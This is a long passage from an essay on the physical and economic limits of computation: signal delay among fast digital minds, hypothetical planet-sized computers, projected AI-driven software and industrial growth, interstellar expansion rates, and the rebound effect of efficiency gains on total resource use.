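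Each mind uses 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times as much as a brain, and Henson assumes the rest of the speed-up comes from hardware 1,000 times more efficient than a brain. The whole community uses about 565 gigawatts, slightly more than Henson's figure of 540 and roughly a sixth of the world's average electricity output. Henson puts the sphere in the deep ocean for cooling. A litre of water per second would carry away each mind's heat while warming by about 5 °C, so the community would need 28,000 cubic metres per second, more than the Mississippi carries. In empty space, the sphere would need about 1,200 square kilometres of radiating area at 300 kelvin, more than 4,000 times its own surface.

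Each tenfold increase in speed makes the sphere ten times narrower and its surface a hundred times smaller, so the community shrinks a hundredfold. It could have 2.8 billion members at 100,000 times human speed, 280,000 at 10 million times, and 2,800 at 100 million times. Henson calls this a "physics-enforced oligarchy". If the minds filled a solid ball instead of a single layer, the community would shrink a thousandfold with each tenfold increase in speed. A solid ball 300 metres wide could hold 14 billion minds, but they would use about 280 terawatts, roughly 14 times as much as humanity uses now, and leave no room for cooling water.

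Cooling would also become harder with each speed-up. With equally efficient hardware, a mind running at 100 million times human speed would use 2 megawatts, and water would have to flow through each 10-centimetre tile at about 10 metres per second. A tenfold speed-up would also leave a hundredth as many minds, each thinking ten times as fast, so the community would do a tenth as much thinking per calendar year. A society that wanted the most thinking from one connected community would therefore make it larger and slower.

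In *Henson On Ems*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objected to Henson's assumptions. "Ems" are Hanson's name for minds copied from human brains. He argued that ems would not reproduce through sex, so competition would favour thrift over showing off, and that running a million times faster should cost about a million times as much. His book *The Age of Em* estimates that cost is roughly proportional to speed for at least a factor of a million above and below human speed. It also proposes tiny physical bodies as an alternative to living in simulations. Small limbs move faster, so a mind running a thousand times faster than a human's could comfortably control a body about a millimetre tall.

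Hanson also doubts that the limits of conversation determine the size of a culture. People had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and many separate cultures remain now that messages take less than a second. Henson's 300 metres may be a sensible limit for a conversation, but a civilisation could be far larger. If a culture can tolerate a two-week round trip, the formula allows one running a million times faster than ours to be 180,000 kilometres wide, about 14 times the width of the Earth.

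### Cannell's slow light

Cannell's 2011 post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes the same effect by dividing the speed of light by the speedup S. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience a year every 30 seconds, and light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, about as fast as a jet airliner. Distant websites would take a subjective day or two to respond, so the mind would do better to keep its own copy of most of the internet.

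Several of Cannell's figures for a mind sped up a billion-fold are wrong by a factor of ten. Light would cover 30 centimetres in a subjective second, not 300, and 3 millimetres in one cycle of a 100-gigahertz chip, not 3 centimetres. Cannell concluded that the core of such a mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer, but light would take a whole subjective second to cross a 30-centimetre case. A mind that needed replies from its own parts within 0.2 subjective seconds could be at most about 3 centimetres wide.

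Cannell recognised that such a small mind would be hard to cool. On Henson's hardware, a mind running a billion times faster than ours would use 20 megawatts. A ball 30 centimetres wide would have to shed 70 megawatts per square metre of its surface, slightly more than the surface of the Sun does. A 3-centimetre ball would have to shed a hundred times more per square metre. A billion-fold speed-up therefore requires either far more efficient hardware than Henson assumed or a mind that needs much less computation than a human brain.

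Data rates also seem slower to a faster mind. A gigabyte-per-second connection would deliver only a kilobyte per subjective second at a million-fold speed-up. Cannell estimated that sending a mind of 10¹⁴ bytes over all the transatlantic cables of 2011 would take ten seconds, or hundreds of thousands of subjective years at a billion-fold speed-up. But at the 8 trillion bits per second that Cannell cites, it would take 100 seconds, or about 3,200 subjective years. Laying more cables would increase data rates but would not reduce signal delay.

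Cannell expects long delays to break societies apart, because groups develop new ideas and dialects faster than they can share them. He compares the situation at a million-fold speed-up to the Roman Empire. That seems too pessimistic, because a reply from the other side of the Earth would take a few subjective days. The Pony Express took about ten days to carry a letter most of the way across the United States, and the eastern and western states still belonged to one nation.

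A billion-fold speed-up would make central rule much harder, because at least four subjective years would pass between a question and its answer. In the seventeenth century, Spain governed the Philippines although an exchange of letters between Madrid and Manila could take two years or more, so even four years might permit some loose rule. Sandberg argues that an empire fails when a province can prepare its defences before the capital's forces arrive. If thinking speeds up and communication doesn't, local governments have more reason to make their own decisions and a better chance of breaking away.

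### Three giant brains

Density, heat and signal delay impose conflicting demands on a computer's design. Sandberg illustrated this in 1999 with three imaginary computers, including a planet-sized "Jupiter brain". The table uses these designs, with some figures corrected. Erasures per second measure how much ordinary, irreversible computation each could do.

| Design | Radius | Mass | Power | Erasures per second | Internal delay | Cycles during that delay |
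|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus, a diamond ball | 9,000 km | 10²⁵ kg | 10¹⁰ W | 3 × 10³² | 0.03 seconds | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Uranos, a swarm around a star | 1 au | 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg | 1.2 × 10²⁶ W | 3 × 10⁴⁶ | 11 minutes | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chronos, a ball of quark matter | 100 km | 5 × 10³⁵ kg | 7 × 10³⁹ W | 7 × 10⁵³ | 0.0003 seconds | 3 × 10²⁰ |

The delay is the time light takes to travel from centre to surface in the two balls, and the average time light takes to travel between distant parts in the swarm.

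Zeus has 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It is close to the maximum size for a ball of solid diamond, because at a radius of about 9,800 kilometres the pressure at the centre would crush the crystal. It runs at 4 kelvin and uses reversible computing, so it needs only about as much power as ten large nuclear reactors produce.

Zeus's processors are 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels during one processor cycle of a trillionth of a second. Each connects to about 100 others, nearly all of them neighbours. Only 1% of the links are long, but they take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. Zeus is therefore mostly cable, with its processors in an outer layer 1,350 metres thick.

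Apart from increasing delay, growth raises the share of a mind's matter that has to carry messages instead of computing. The number of processors in a ball grows with the cube of its radius, and the average length of a long link grows with the radius, so the volume of cable would grow with the fourth power. If cables and processors are similarly dense, κ falls as the mind grows, even when cooling isn't a problem.

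Uranos is a Dyson swarm made from all the matter in the planets except hydrogen and helium. Sandberg assumes that it turns 30% of the Sun's light into work, which is 1.2 × 10²⁶ watts, not the 3 × 10²⁵ given in the original paper. Uranos has 17 times the mass of Zeus and could erase about 10¹⁴ times as many bits per second, not the 10²² times that Sandberg gives. Its signal delay is about 20,000 times longer. Sandberg suggests combining the designs, with cold balls like Zeus orbiting outside the swarm to store information while the swarm computes.

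Chronos could not exist as described. Its radius is 100 kilometres, but any object of its mass becomes a black hole if its radius is less than about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relies partly on rapid rotation to hold it up, but even spinning at nearly the speed of light, a body that small could have only about 1/3,700 of the spin it would need. The most similar real object is a neutron star, with a radius of about 10 kilometres and a mass of at most two or three Suns.

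Still, shrinking a mind helps keep its parts synchronised only if they don't speed up by a larger factor than the mind shrinks. Chronos's parts work on the timescale of nuclear reactions, about 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so they run through 3 × 10²⁰ cycles while light travels from the centre to the surface. Of the three machines, Chronos has by far the shortest delay in seconds but by far the longest in cycles.

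### Minds designed for delay

A mind can be much larger than the formula gives if its parts rarely have to wait for one another. Sandberg's 1999 paper points out that the human brain already works partly this way. Fast, simple systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems correct them. People feel they consciously decide on actions that their brains began several hundred milliseconds earlier. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could have many more such levels, with the highest running very slowly, and still feel like one mind.

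Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, apply this to machines powered by the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. Delays there would range from days to years. They suggest that delay may matter more than power for whether such a machine is one intelligence or a loose federation. They favour "map locally, reduce rarely", doing as much work as possible among neighbouring parts and combining results only when necessary.

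A large computer can add up a list of numbers with little long-distance communication. A billion processors holding one number each can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish after 30 rounds. If the processors formed a swarm around a star, neighbours could do nearly all the rounds, and only the last few would need signals to cross the swarm. Predicting the paths of three bodies that attract one another is harder to divide because each step must be finished before the next can begin, so a small, fast computer would finish sooner than a huge, slow one.

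Curtis and colleagues report the view that a unified mind may have no maximum size, provided its design adapts to longer delays. But its highest level would think very slowly. In a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, a message to the far side and its reply would take 33 minutes, so the mind could complete about 16,000 such exchanges a year. A human brain, at 0.2 seconds per exchange, would complete as many in less than an hour. The mind might still be extremely capable, because each exchange could draw on a vast amount of local computation. It would suit problems that need a great deal of computation and few joint decisions.

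### Many small communities

Signal delay limits the size of one closely connected mind or society, but it doesn't limit how many can exist. If N of these each have mass m, their total mass is N × m, and the formula restricts only m.

Some objections to Henson and Cannell concern the ways fast minds could cope with waiting. One of Henson's readers pointed out that Magellan's backers didn't sit idle for three years while the ships sailed around the world, and that a fast mind could run a thousand projects at once. A reader of Cannell's post expected distant minds to send longer messages, as letter writers once did. Minds could also slow down for a long journey, and *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) notes that hibernation would make arrival seem instant. Minds that slow down fall behind their rivals, as they would near a black hole, but a civilisation could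 send slow minds on the journey and keep its fast ones at home. Cannell replied that the case against expansion rests on poor economic returns rather than impatience, so these objections barely weaken it, though they do show that delay alone is no reason to stay home.

Another reader of Henson's article, Tim Freeman, accepted that organised communities of fast minds might be small. But he argued that if each founds more than one new community, and those do the same, they eventually fill the universe with computers, even if the result is "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms". This growth needs no central control. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* makes a similar point about beings with ordinary lifespans. An "interstellar Napoleon" could not rule colonies farther away than light travels in a lifetime, so a species spread across many stars would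 become a collection of separate cultures, which the paper calls a supercivilization.

Henson has since become less certain, having considered whether an alien data centre might be causing the irregular dimming of Tabby's Star. Henson (2024), in *Will Advanced Civilizations Ever Build Dyson Spheres?*, estimates that the largest object blocking the light would be about 450,000 kilometres wide, so a signal would take 1.5 seconds to cross it. If its builders tolerated only a round trip that felt like two seconds to them, they would have to think at about two-thirds of human speed. Most astronomers attribute the dimming to dust. Even if the object were a data centre, its width would reveal little about its speed, as Zaiboc (2024) replied in *ETs/Aliens*. It could contain hundreds of fast, independent civilisations that seldom talked to each other, and these could contain smaller and faster groups,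 down to single minds.

Resch (2024), in *Upload/Download*, agrees with Henson that future populations will be miniaturised and local, and expects many copies of each large group of people, for safety, which would multiply the number of minds. A thousand of Henson's ocean spheres would hold 28 billion minds. If each mind weighed a kilogram, they would weigh 28 million tonnes in total, less than 1% of the cement the world makes in a year. But they would release 565 terawatts of heat, or about 1.1 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is roughly a third of the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. Heat would limit the number of spheres on Earth long before space in the ocean did, and a society that wanted more would have a reason to build elsewhere.

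Signal delay would not stop a superintelligence from expanding. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, considers a civilisation that spreads from galaxy to galaxy in an expanding universe. If its net speed is more than about 26% of the speed of light, most of the space it finally occupies will be too far away ever to send a signal to its home galaxy. The colonies there could still go on using matter.

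## The race between density and expansion

An intelligence can increase its total computation by using more mass, m, or by raising its computational density, κ. The faster-growing of the two would change over time, so whether density appears to be growing faster than mass depends on when they are compared.

### Software gains come first

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, chip design second and chip production last. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can produce the necessary training data from their own staff's work. Chip researchers mostly work outside AI companies, pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and have to test ideas in physical experiments. Making chips takes physical labour from the mine to the finished factory, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. The delays lengthen in the same order. Training a new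 model takes the least time, refitting factories and printing a stock of new chips takes many months, and building a factory takes longest.

A feedback loop speeds up only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. Otherwise the first burst of progress after automation fades. For software, Forethought uses an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and gives software alone about a 50% chance of accelerating. The chance rises to 75% for software and chip technology together, and to 90% when chip production is added, leaving aside regulation and war. Chip production is the most likely of the three to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and better robot designs increase output further. It is also the only loop that needs much new matter.

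In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows. If this took a year and the mass of the world's AI hardware doubled in that time, capability per kilogram would rise about a thousandfold while mass rose twofold. But all of that gain would come from a, the useful work from each operation, and κ might hardly change. This would support the per-unit claim without showing that machines were getting denser faster than they were multiplying.

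### How far each loop can run

Software progress would also end. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) bases its estimate of 12 orders of magnitude of software progress on human learning. A person uses roughly 10²⁴ operations to learn over a lifetime, while training a model of GPT-6's size, still a projection at the time, would take about 10²⁹. Software would therefore need to improve by five orders to learn as efficiently as a person. It could improve further, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution had to build brains that fit biological constraints. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders for such shortcomings and takes the midpoint, 7, to reach 12.

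The first five orders of magnitude assume that an operation in a chip is worth as much as one in a brain, and the rest are based more on judgement than measurement. It is easier to bound how long the growth would last. Effective compute, which combines better software with more and better chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, 12 orders of magnitude would last 12 years. At one doubling a day, which Forethought thinks might be the theoretical maximum, they would last 40 days.

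Forethought estimates that chips could improve by 6.5 orders of magnitude in operations per joule before reaching the Landauer limit, assuming that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits. The Vera Rubin rack is 5.4 orders of magnitude from the same limit if each operation counts as 250 elementary ones. The arithmetic itself erases roughly ten bits, since two 8-bit inputs become one 8-bit output. But an ordinary circuit also erases bits at nearly every gate, so a chip that erased only ten would already be using reversible logic inside each multiplication. The 5.4 figure is therefore the better one for ordinary logic.

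Estimates of how much present-day silicon can improve differ more. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, find room for a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement, and Forethought uses 200-fold. Frank's expected floor for practical silicon leaves the Vera Rubin rack room for only about a fivefold improvement.

Forethought bases its estimate for chip production on power. It puts AI chips' use at 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, so their share could grow perhaps a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these increases give five orders of magnitude, and collecting the Sun's light in space would add nine more. The first hundredfold increase would need new chips but hardly any new power stations, while nearly all later growth would require industry to build on an enormous scale.

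### Factories that build factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how material growth might speed up in three stages. First, AI systems would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Forethought reaches this estimate by multiplying a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs. That gain would happen only once. Robots would then take over physical work, including building more robots and factories, and the stock of machines could grow exponentially. Finally, very small machines would do the building, because small things are quicker to make.

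Forethought estimates the first doubling time of a robot economy in two ways. American manufacturers own physical capital worth about two years of their output, so factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Running them day and night under better management might cut this to a year or less. The second estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, six times what a human labourer earns, because it never sleeps and works as well as the best people. It would pay for itself in five months. But new robots need new factories, and building those in weeks would cost far more than building them over a year or two, so Forethought again estimates roughly a year.

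Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure from government tables of what each industry buys from every other. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Binder gives a doubling time of about a year if labour were free, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shortens this to between four and eight months after allowing for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other adjustments. Today's economy could not start at that pace because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal.

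Energy sets the tightest limit on growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* uses each sector's payback time, the time its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and its inputs, as a cap on the growth of the whole economy. With current technology, energy production has the longest payback time. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong made a related point about solar-powered factories, whose panels must first generate as much energy as it took to make them. If a panel does that in a year and all its power goes into making more panels, the number of panels doubles about every eight months, no matter how capable the robots are. Superintelligent engineers could shorten the payback time only by redesigning the panels.

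Materials are a lesser obstacle. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Binder does not regard scarce raw materials as a hard barrier, and the reader conceded that people would use less of them as prices rose.

Growth might also speed up. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before robots become cheap enough for the growth rate itself to double. If the first doubling takes a year, each such stage takes half as long as the one before, and the total time converges on two to ten years. The formula gives an infinite number of robots at that point, so some other limit must stop the acceleration first. Forethought uses living things to estimate how fast replication could become. Rats can double their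 numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, and both have brains. These are optimistic guides for machines, because animals don't need smelted steel, but they leave open the possibility that mass could grow nearly as fast as density plausibly could.

### The matter within reach

To estimate how long that could continue, suppose the world's AI machines weigh as much as 200,000 of the older NVIDIA racks, or 3 × 10⁸ kilograms. A tenfold error in this guess would change the headroom in mass by only one order of magnitude. The last column gives the time the Sun would take to produce the energy needed to lift each body apart against its own gravity.

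| Source of matter | Mass (kg) | Headroom in mass (orders of magnitude) | Years at one doubling a year | Sun's whole output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 3 × 10²³ | 15 | 50 | 80 minutes |
| Earth | 6 × 10²⁴ | 16 | 54 | 1 week |
| All eight planets | 3 × 10²⁷ | 19 | 63 | 200 years |
| The Sun | 2 × 10³⁰ | 22 | 72 | 30 million years |
| The Milky Way's stars and gas | 2 × 10⁴¹ | 33 | – | – |

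Exponential growth could use up the rocky planets within a human lifetime before reaching Jupiter, which accounts for nearly all of the 200 years. The Sun would be much harder to use up. *On Eating the Sun* argues that machines will consume most of it within 10,000 years, because rivals compete for matter and even a coordinated civilisation could convert it into machines now and into something else later. Dismantling the whole Sun in that time would take nearly 3,000 times its present power output. Burning about 0.03% of its mass in fusion reactors would supply the energy, so the schedule is possible in principle, but it depends on handling that much power rather than on how quickly factories can copy themselves.

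### Beyond the nearest star

Past the edge of the planetary system, growth depends on travel. If settlers spread in every direction at speed v through space with an average density of matter ρ, the mass they have reached after time t is

m = (4/3)πρ(vt)³

and the growth rate of that mass is

g(m) = 3/t

When a civilisation expands at a constant speed, the percentage growth rate of its mass doesn't depend on that speed or on the density of matter. Its mass grows 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years, and 0.0003% after a million years. Doubling its territory at any stage takes another 26% of the time it has already spent expanding. Ships that go twice as fast reach eight times as much matter at every date, but they don't raise the percentage growth rate.

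Even 3/t is an overestimate, because the Milky Way is a disc about a thousand light years thick. Once the frontier has passed through both faces, it can spread only sideways, and the growth rate drops to 2/t. The rate falls to almost nothing at the rim, until ships reach the next galaxy.

The energy needed to launch probes is unlikely to slow expansion. A kilogram moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, about what humanity uses in 23 seconds, and at half the speed of light it carries about 12 minutes' worth. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg found that a civilisation with a swarm of collectors around its star could send self-replicating probes towards every galaxy within reach, at between 50% and 99% of the speed of light, using about six hours of the star's output. Cannell's argument that starships take too many resources compared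 with better computers is sound for a civilisation like ours, but much weaker for one whose industry has grown that far.

Replication also means that most of the resources come from outside the home system, since each probe builds its successors from local material. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates that such probes could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years. The fastest estimate implies a frontier that crosses 100,000 light years at 2.5% of the speed of light. Ships that flew at 10% of the speed of light in ten-light-year hops would match that pace if they paused for 300 years at every stop, a very long time for an industry that doubles yearly.

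Some scientists doubt that anyone would send such probes. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a wise civilisation would refuse to build them, because a mutated probe might turn the whole galaxy into copies of itself. Wiley answers that visiting every star takes about 100 billion replications, whereas a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a tumour kills one person and a runaway probe might have no natural limit. Wiley's better argument is that engineers can build in checks that make a faulty copy fail as soon as it is made. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand worried instead that some probes would evolve to prey on others. But predators could hardly catch probes fleeing outward at full speed in every direction, and any matter they did capture would still end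 up in machines.

Since the growth rate is so low, a lone civilisation loses very little by waiting. One that stays at home for its first century and then expands will, a million years later, have about 0.03% less territory than if it had left at once. It may even gain territory by waiting, because a ship that leaves a century later at half the speed of light overtakes one travelling at a tenth of the speed of light after 12.5 light years. So the sensible plan for a civilisation with no rivals is to improve its machines first and travel afterwards. While it is improving them, it will resemble a civilisation that has turned inward, though it has only postponed its expansion.

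### A model in two phases

A simple model shows how long this might be. Density doubles at a steady rate until it reaches its ceiling. Mass doubles once a year until the planets run out, after which ships carry the growth outward at a tenth of the speed of light. The model uses two values for how far density can rise. The first, ten orders of magnitude, is roughly the gap between the Vera Rubin rack and the lower estimate for Drexler's mechanical processors. The second, twenty-five, is slightly more than the gap between the rack and solid carbon in which every atom computes.

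| Headroom in density | Density doubles every | Density growth ends after | Growth in mass by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 orders | 2 years | 66 years | 17 to 19 orders |
| 25 orders | 2 years | 166 years | about 19 orders |
| 10 orders | month | 2.8 years | 7-fold |
| 25 orders | month | 6.9 years | 120-fold |

If density doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, growth in mass contributes more to total computation from the start. If density can rise by only ten orders of magnitude, its contribution never catches up. If it can rise by 25, it overtakes mass after about 125 years, when the planets are nearly used up and the ships have reached very few destinations.

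If density doubles every month, it contributes far more to growth than mass does at first. With ten orders of magnitude of headroom, mass catches up after 33 years. The case with 25 orders favours turning inward the most. For mass to catch up, it would have to grow by more than the planets of a single star allow. A civilisation that used only planets would need those of about a million stars, which is all the stars within some 400 light years, and its ships would take about 4,000 years to get there. Until then, the civilisation would have grown mainly by using matter better, even while it took apart one planetary system after another.

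Mass never falls in any of these cases, because the model takes its growth for granted and leaves out how much computation anyone wants.

The monthly rate is also harder to reach than it looks. To double its average density in a month, a builder must replace all its machines with ones twice as dense, or a third of them with ones four times as dense. An industry able to rebuild a third of its stock every month could instead add a third to it every month, if it had the raw material and power, and double its mass in about ten weeks. Raising density quickly through new hardware therefore needs nearly the same factories as expanding quickly. Recycling saves mining and launching, so staying put still has some advantage, especially for a civilisation that had run short of nearby matter or had no safe way to shed more heat.

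Heat would probably lengthen the whole schedule. The estimate of 25 orders of magnitude of headroom is based on what atoms could do and leaves out radiators, but a kilogram of Drexler's processors already needs about 13 tonnes of foil to stay cool in space. If the practical limit on density is lower, density growth ends sooner and the inward phase is shorter.

### Does density growth have to end?

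In the 2011 discussion of *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, one of Cannell's readers expected Moore's law to "peter out shortly in solar years" among very fast minds. After that, rivals would all have the same computation per unit of matter (κ) and would differ only in how much matter they had (m).

The argument depends on there being rivals. A lone civilisation loses almost nothing by waiting a century, but two groups from the same planet can't both wait safely, because the one that leaves first at top speed reaches every star ahead of the other. Another comment in the discussion gave a reason for them to cooperate. The most entropy that a quantity of matter can hold grows with the square of its mass if the matter forms a black hole. Two groups with equal mass could therefore dispose of four times as much entropy together as either could alone, so they would lose by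 burning resources in a race. If that is the final binding limit, it also makes mass more valuable, since doubling it would quadruple the number of bits a civilisation could ever erase.

Cannell's own post supplies the best reason to expect gains in density to end early, because faster improvement would exhaust them sooner. Cannell imagines a new generation of hardware every eight hours, and notes that even this would feel like a million years to a mind running a billion times faster than ours. If each generation doubled density, 33 generations would use up ten orders of magnitude in 11 days, and 83 would use up 25 orders in four weeks.

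Cannell answered that history has only ever accelerated. The simplest curves that fit the record climb to infinity at a finite date, and a future reversal would be an extra assumption. In Cannell's view, readers who expected the acceleration to end were imposing a limit on a civilisation millions of times larger and older than ours. Physics might also allow civilisations to engineer space and time, start new universes, or make matter and energy from nothing.

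Other readers found weaknesses. One pointed out that growth that later levels off looks the same beforehand as growth that doesn't, so the record to date cannot distinguish them. Another argued that a curve reaching infinity shows only where the model fails, not what happens next. The same reader noted that Moore's law has a known cause, the shrinking of components, which has a known limit. The hypothesis that unknown physics then continues the trend fits the past no better than the hypothesis that the trend stops, so the past gives no reason to raise the first hypothesis's low initial probability. A third reader, commenting on the same post, asked why the speed of light should be unbreakable and the limits on density not. Cannell's case for turning inward does rely on light being slow, so it treats one part of known physics as final and another as provisional.

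Cannell also argued that known physics leaves almost unlimited room for computation, because two colliding particles that each carry N bits have on the order of 2^N possible outcomes. But a system with 2^N possible states stores only N bits, and its energy still limits how fast it can change state. For a kilogram of matter, that limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Reversible computing, which Cannell also invoked, reduces the heat from each operation but doesn't raise this limit.

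Going from the Vera Rubin rack to a kilogram that uses all its rest energy for computation would take 111 doublings of computation per kilogram, or 222 years at one doubling every two years. Keeping up that pace while ships crossed the galaxy would take about 500,000 doublings. For the reply to hold, nearly all of those would have to come from discoveries in physics that nobody can describe.

A weaker version of the reply is easier to defend. Expansion becomes so slow that density wouldn't need to keep doubling every two years to stay ahead. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have reached about 17 stars after a century and about 100 billion after a million years, a gain of ten orders of magnitude. Density would only have to gain more than that over the same period. Known physics allows a gain of ten orders between solid carbon and the full use of rest energy, if anyone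 ever learns to compute with it, so the two would be roughly level without new physics.

Neither version shows that a civilisation would stay small, because a better computer design is worth more to a civilisation with more matter to build from. If someone at home discovered how to compute with rest energy, the settlers could learn of it by radio and apply it to 100 billion stars. A discovery would favour staying at home only if extra mass could not multiply its benefits, as with a way to make matter from nothing anywhere. Cannell's new universes might qualify, but no experiment or accepted theory suggests that anyone could make one or get an answer out of it.

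## What efficiency gains have done to total use so far

A builder with better machines can do the same work with fewer of them, or keep the same number and do more. The two-phase model leaves this choice out because it assumes that mass grows. People have faced this choice many times, and economists have argued about the results since the age of steam.

### Coal and the rebound effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons rejected the common expectation that better steam engines would make Britain's coal last longer, writing that "the very contrary is the truth" (quoted in *Quotes, data and comments*). Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they burned per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so they must have been making over thirty times as much iron.

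Economists call the rise in use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. If the rise exceeds the saving, total use goes up, and they call it backfire or the Jevons paradox. Jevons's wider fears about coal have held up less well. According to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), John Maynard Keynes called his argument for them "over-strained and exaggerated" in 1936.

### When efficiency lowers total use

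Write η (eta) for efficiency, the operations per second that a machine performs for each unit of some resource it uses. If the resource is mass, η is the density κ. If it is power, η is operations per joule. Resource use, R, is then

R = C / η

Suppose the price of an operation falls in step with efficiency, so that doubling η halves the price. The price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, C grows in proportion to η^ε, and therefore

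R ∝ η^(ε − 1)

Greater efficiency lowers total use only if ε is below one, meaning that demand rises proportionally less than efficiency. The table shows the effect of doubling efficiency.

| Elasticity, ε | Operations demanded | Resource use | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | down 50% | none |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | down 29% | 41% |
| 1 | twice as many | unchanged | 100% |
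| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | up 41% | 183% |

Prices often fall by less than the rule assumes. Jevons pointed out that an economical engine costs more to buy and maintain than a simple one. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that electricity for AI costs little compared with hardware. If electricity made up a tenth of the price of an operation, halving the energy per operation would lower the price by only 5%. Even with an elasticity of 2, demand would rise by 11%, so energy use would fall by 45%.

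But AI chips have been getting cheaper as well as more efficient. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. It also estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year. The price of computation has therefore fallen roughly in step with efficiency, as the rule requires.

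Demand can also grow for reasons that have nothing to do with price, such as rising incomes. If g₀ is the growth in demand from those other causes, then

g(R) = g₀ − (1 − ε) × g(η)

An elasticity just below one therefore reduces total use only if efficiency improves very quickly or nothing else is increasing demand.

### Materials and the economy

Magee and Devezas (2016) used a model of this kind in *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory* to ask whether technical progress reduces total material use. Their g₀ is population growth plus the effect of rising income, and they assume that demand responds as strongly to income as to price. If population grows 1% a year and income per person 3%, efficiency must improve by more than 5% a year for total use to fall when the elasticity is 0.5, and by more than 37% a year when it is 0.9.

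They applied the model to 57 cases with long records of price and production: 40 chemicals and materials, 13 energy technologies and 4 electronic products. They used the yearly fall in price as a proxy for the gain in efficiency. According to the model, use of materials did not fall in any of the 57 cases.

The result is firmest for the chemicals, because their production figures measure the amount of material directly. Production grew in all 40 cases, so the conclusion hardly depends on the model, but these records end by 1972. The electronic products are more recent and much closer to the boundary between growing and shrinking use of material. Transistor production grew 1.63-fold a year from 1969 to 2005, while the price fell by the same factor. The two rates also matched for hard disks. Both products count as growing users of material only because the model adds 2% a year for population,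 though total production presumably already includes the extra buyers. On this evidence, efficiency and demand cancelled out for transistors and hard disks, while demand clearly grew faster than efficiency for memory chips and laser diodes.

Magee and Devezas also examined world use of 69 materials from 1960 to 2010 and found that it declined for only six. Laws against toxic substances explain the declines in asbestos, beryllium, mercury and thallium, and other materials probably replaced wool and tellurium. Use of synthetic fibres grew by far more than use of wool fell.

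Silicon is the case nearest to computing. The number of transistors sold rose about a billionfold between 1968 and 2005, while the silicon needed for each one fell sharply. Total silicon use still grew by 345% from 1970, somewhat less than the world economy's 472%. If transistors had stayed at their 1968 size, silicon use would in theory have grown at least 100,000 times as much, though Magee and Devezas concede that nobody would have bought so many large ones. Much of the growth came from outside electronics, and solar cells now use more silicon than chips do. The figures very strongly support the claim that material use per unit falls and count against the claim that total use falls, but they don't isolate the silicon in computers.

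Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, reached a more hopeful conclusion in the 2019 book *More from Less*. Of 72 resources that the US Geological Survey tracks, McAfee found that American use of all but six had passed its peak, even though the economy was still growing. The anthropologist Jason Hickel objected that such figures leave out the materials other countries use to make American imports. Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues counted such materials for 186 countries in 2015 and found that national use rose by 6% on average for every 10% rise in output. Measuring the mass of an AI cabinet raises the same problem of whether to include its power station.

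Kemp-Benedict (2018), in *Dematerialization, Decoupling, and Productivity Change*, agrees that resource use has grown more slowly than the economy without falling in absolute terms. The paper attributes this partly to firms working hardest to save on the inputs that take the largest share of their spending, so a resource that becomes cheap gets less attention. By this reasoning, an AI company that spends mostly on chips would work harder to save chips than electricity.

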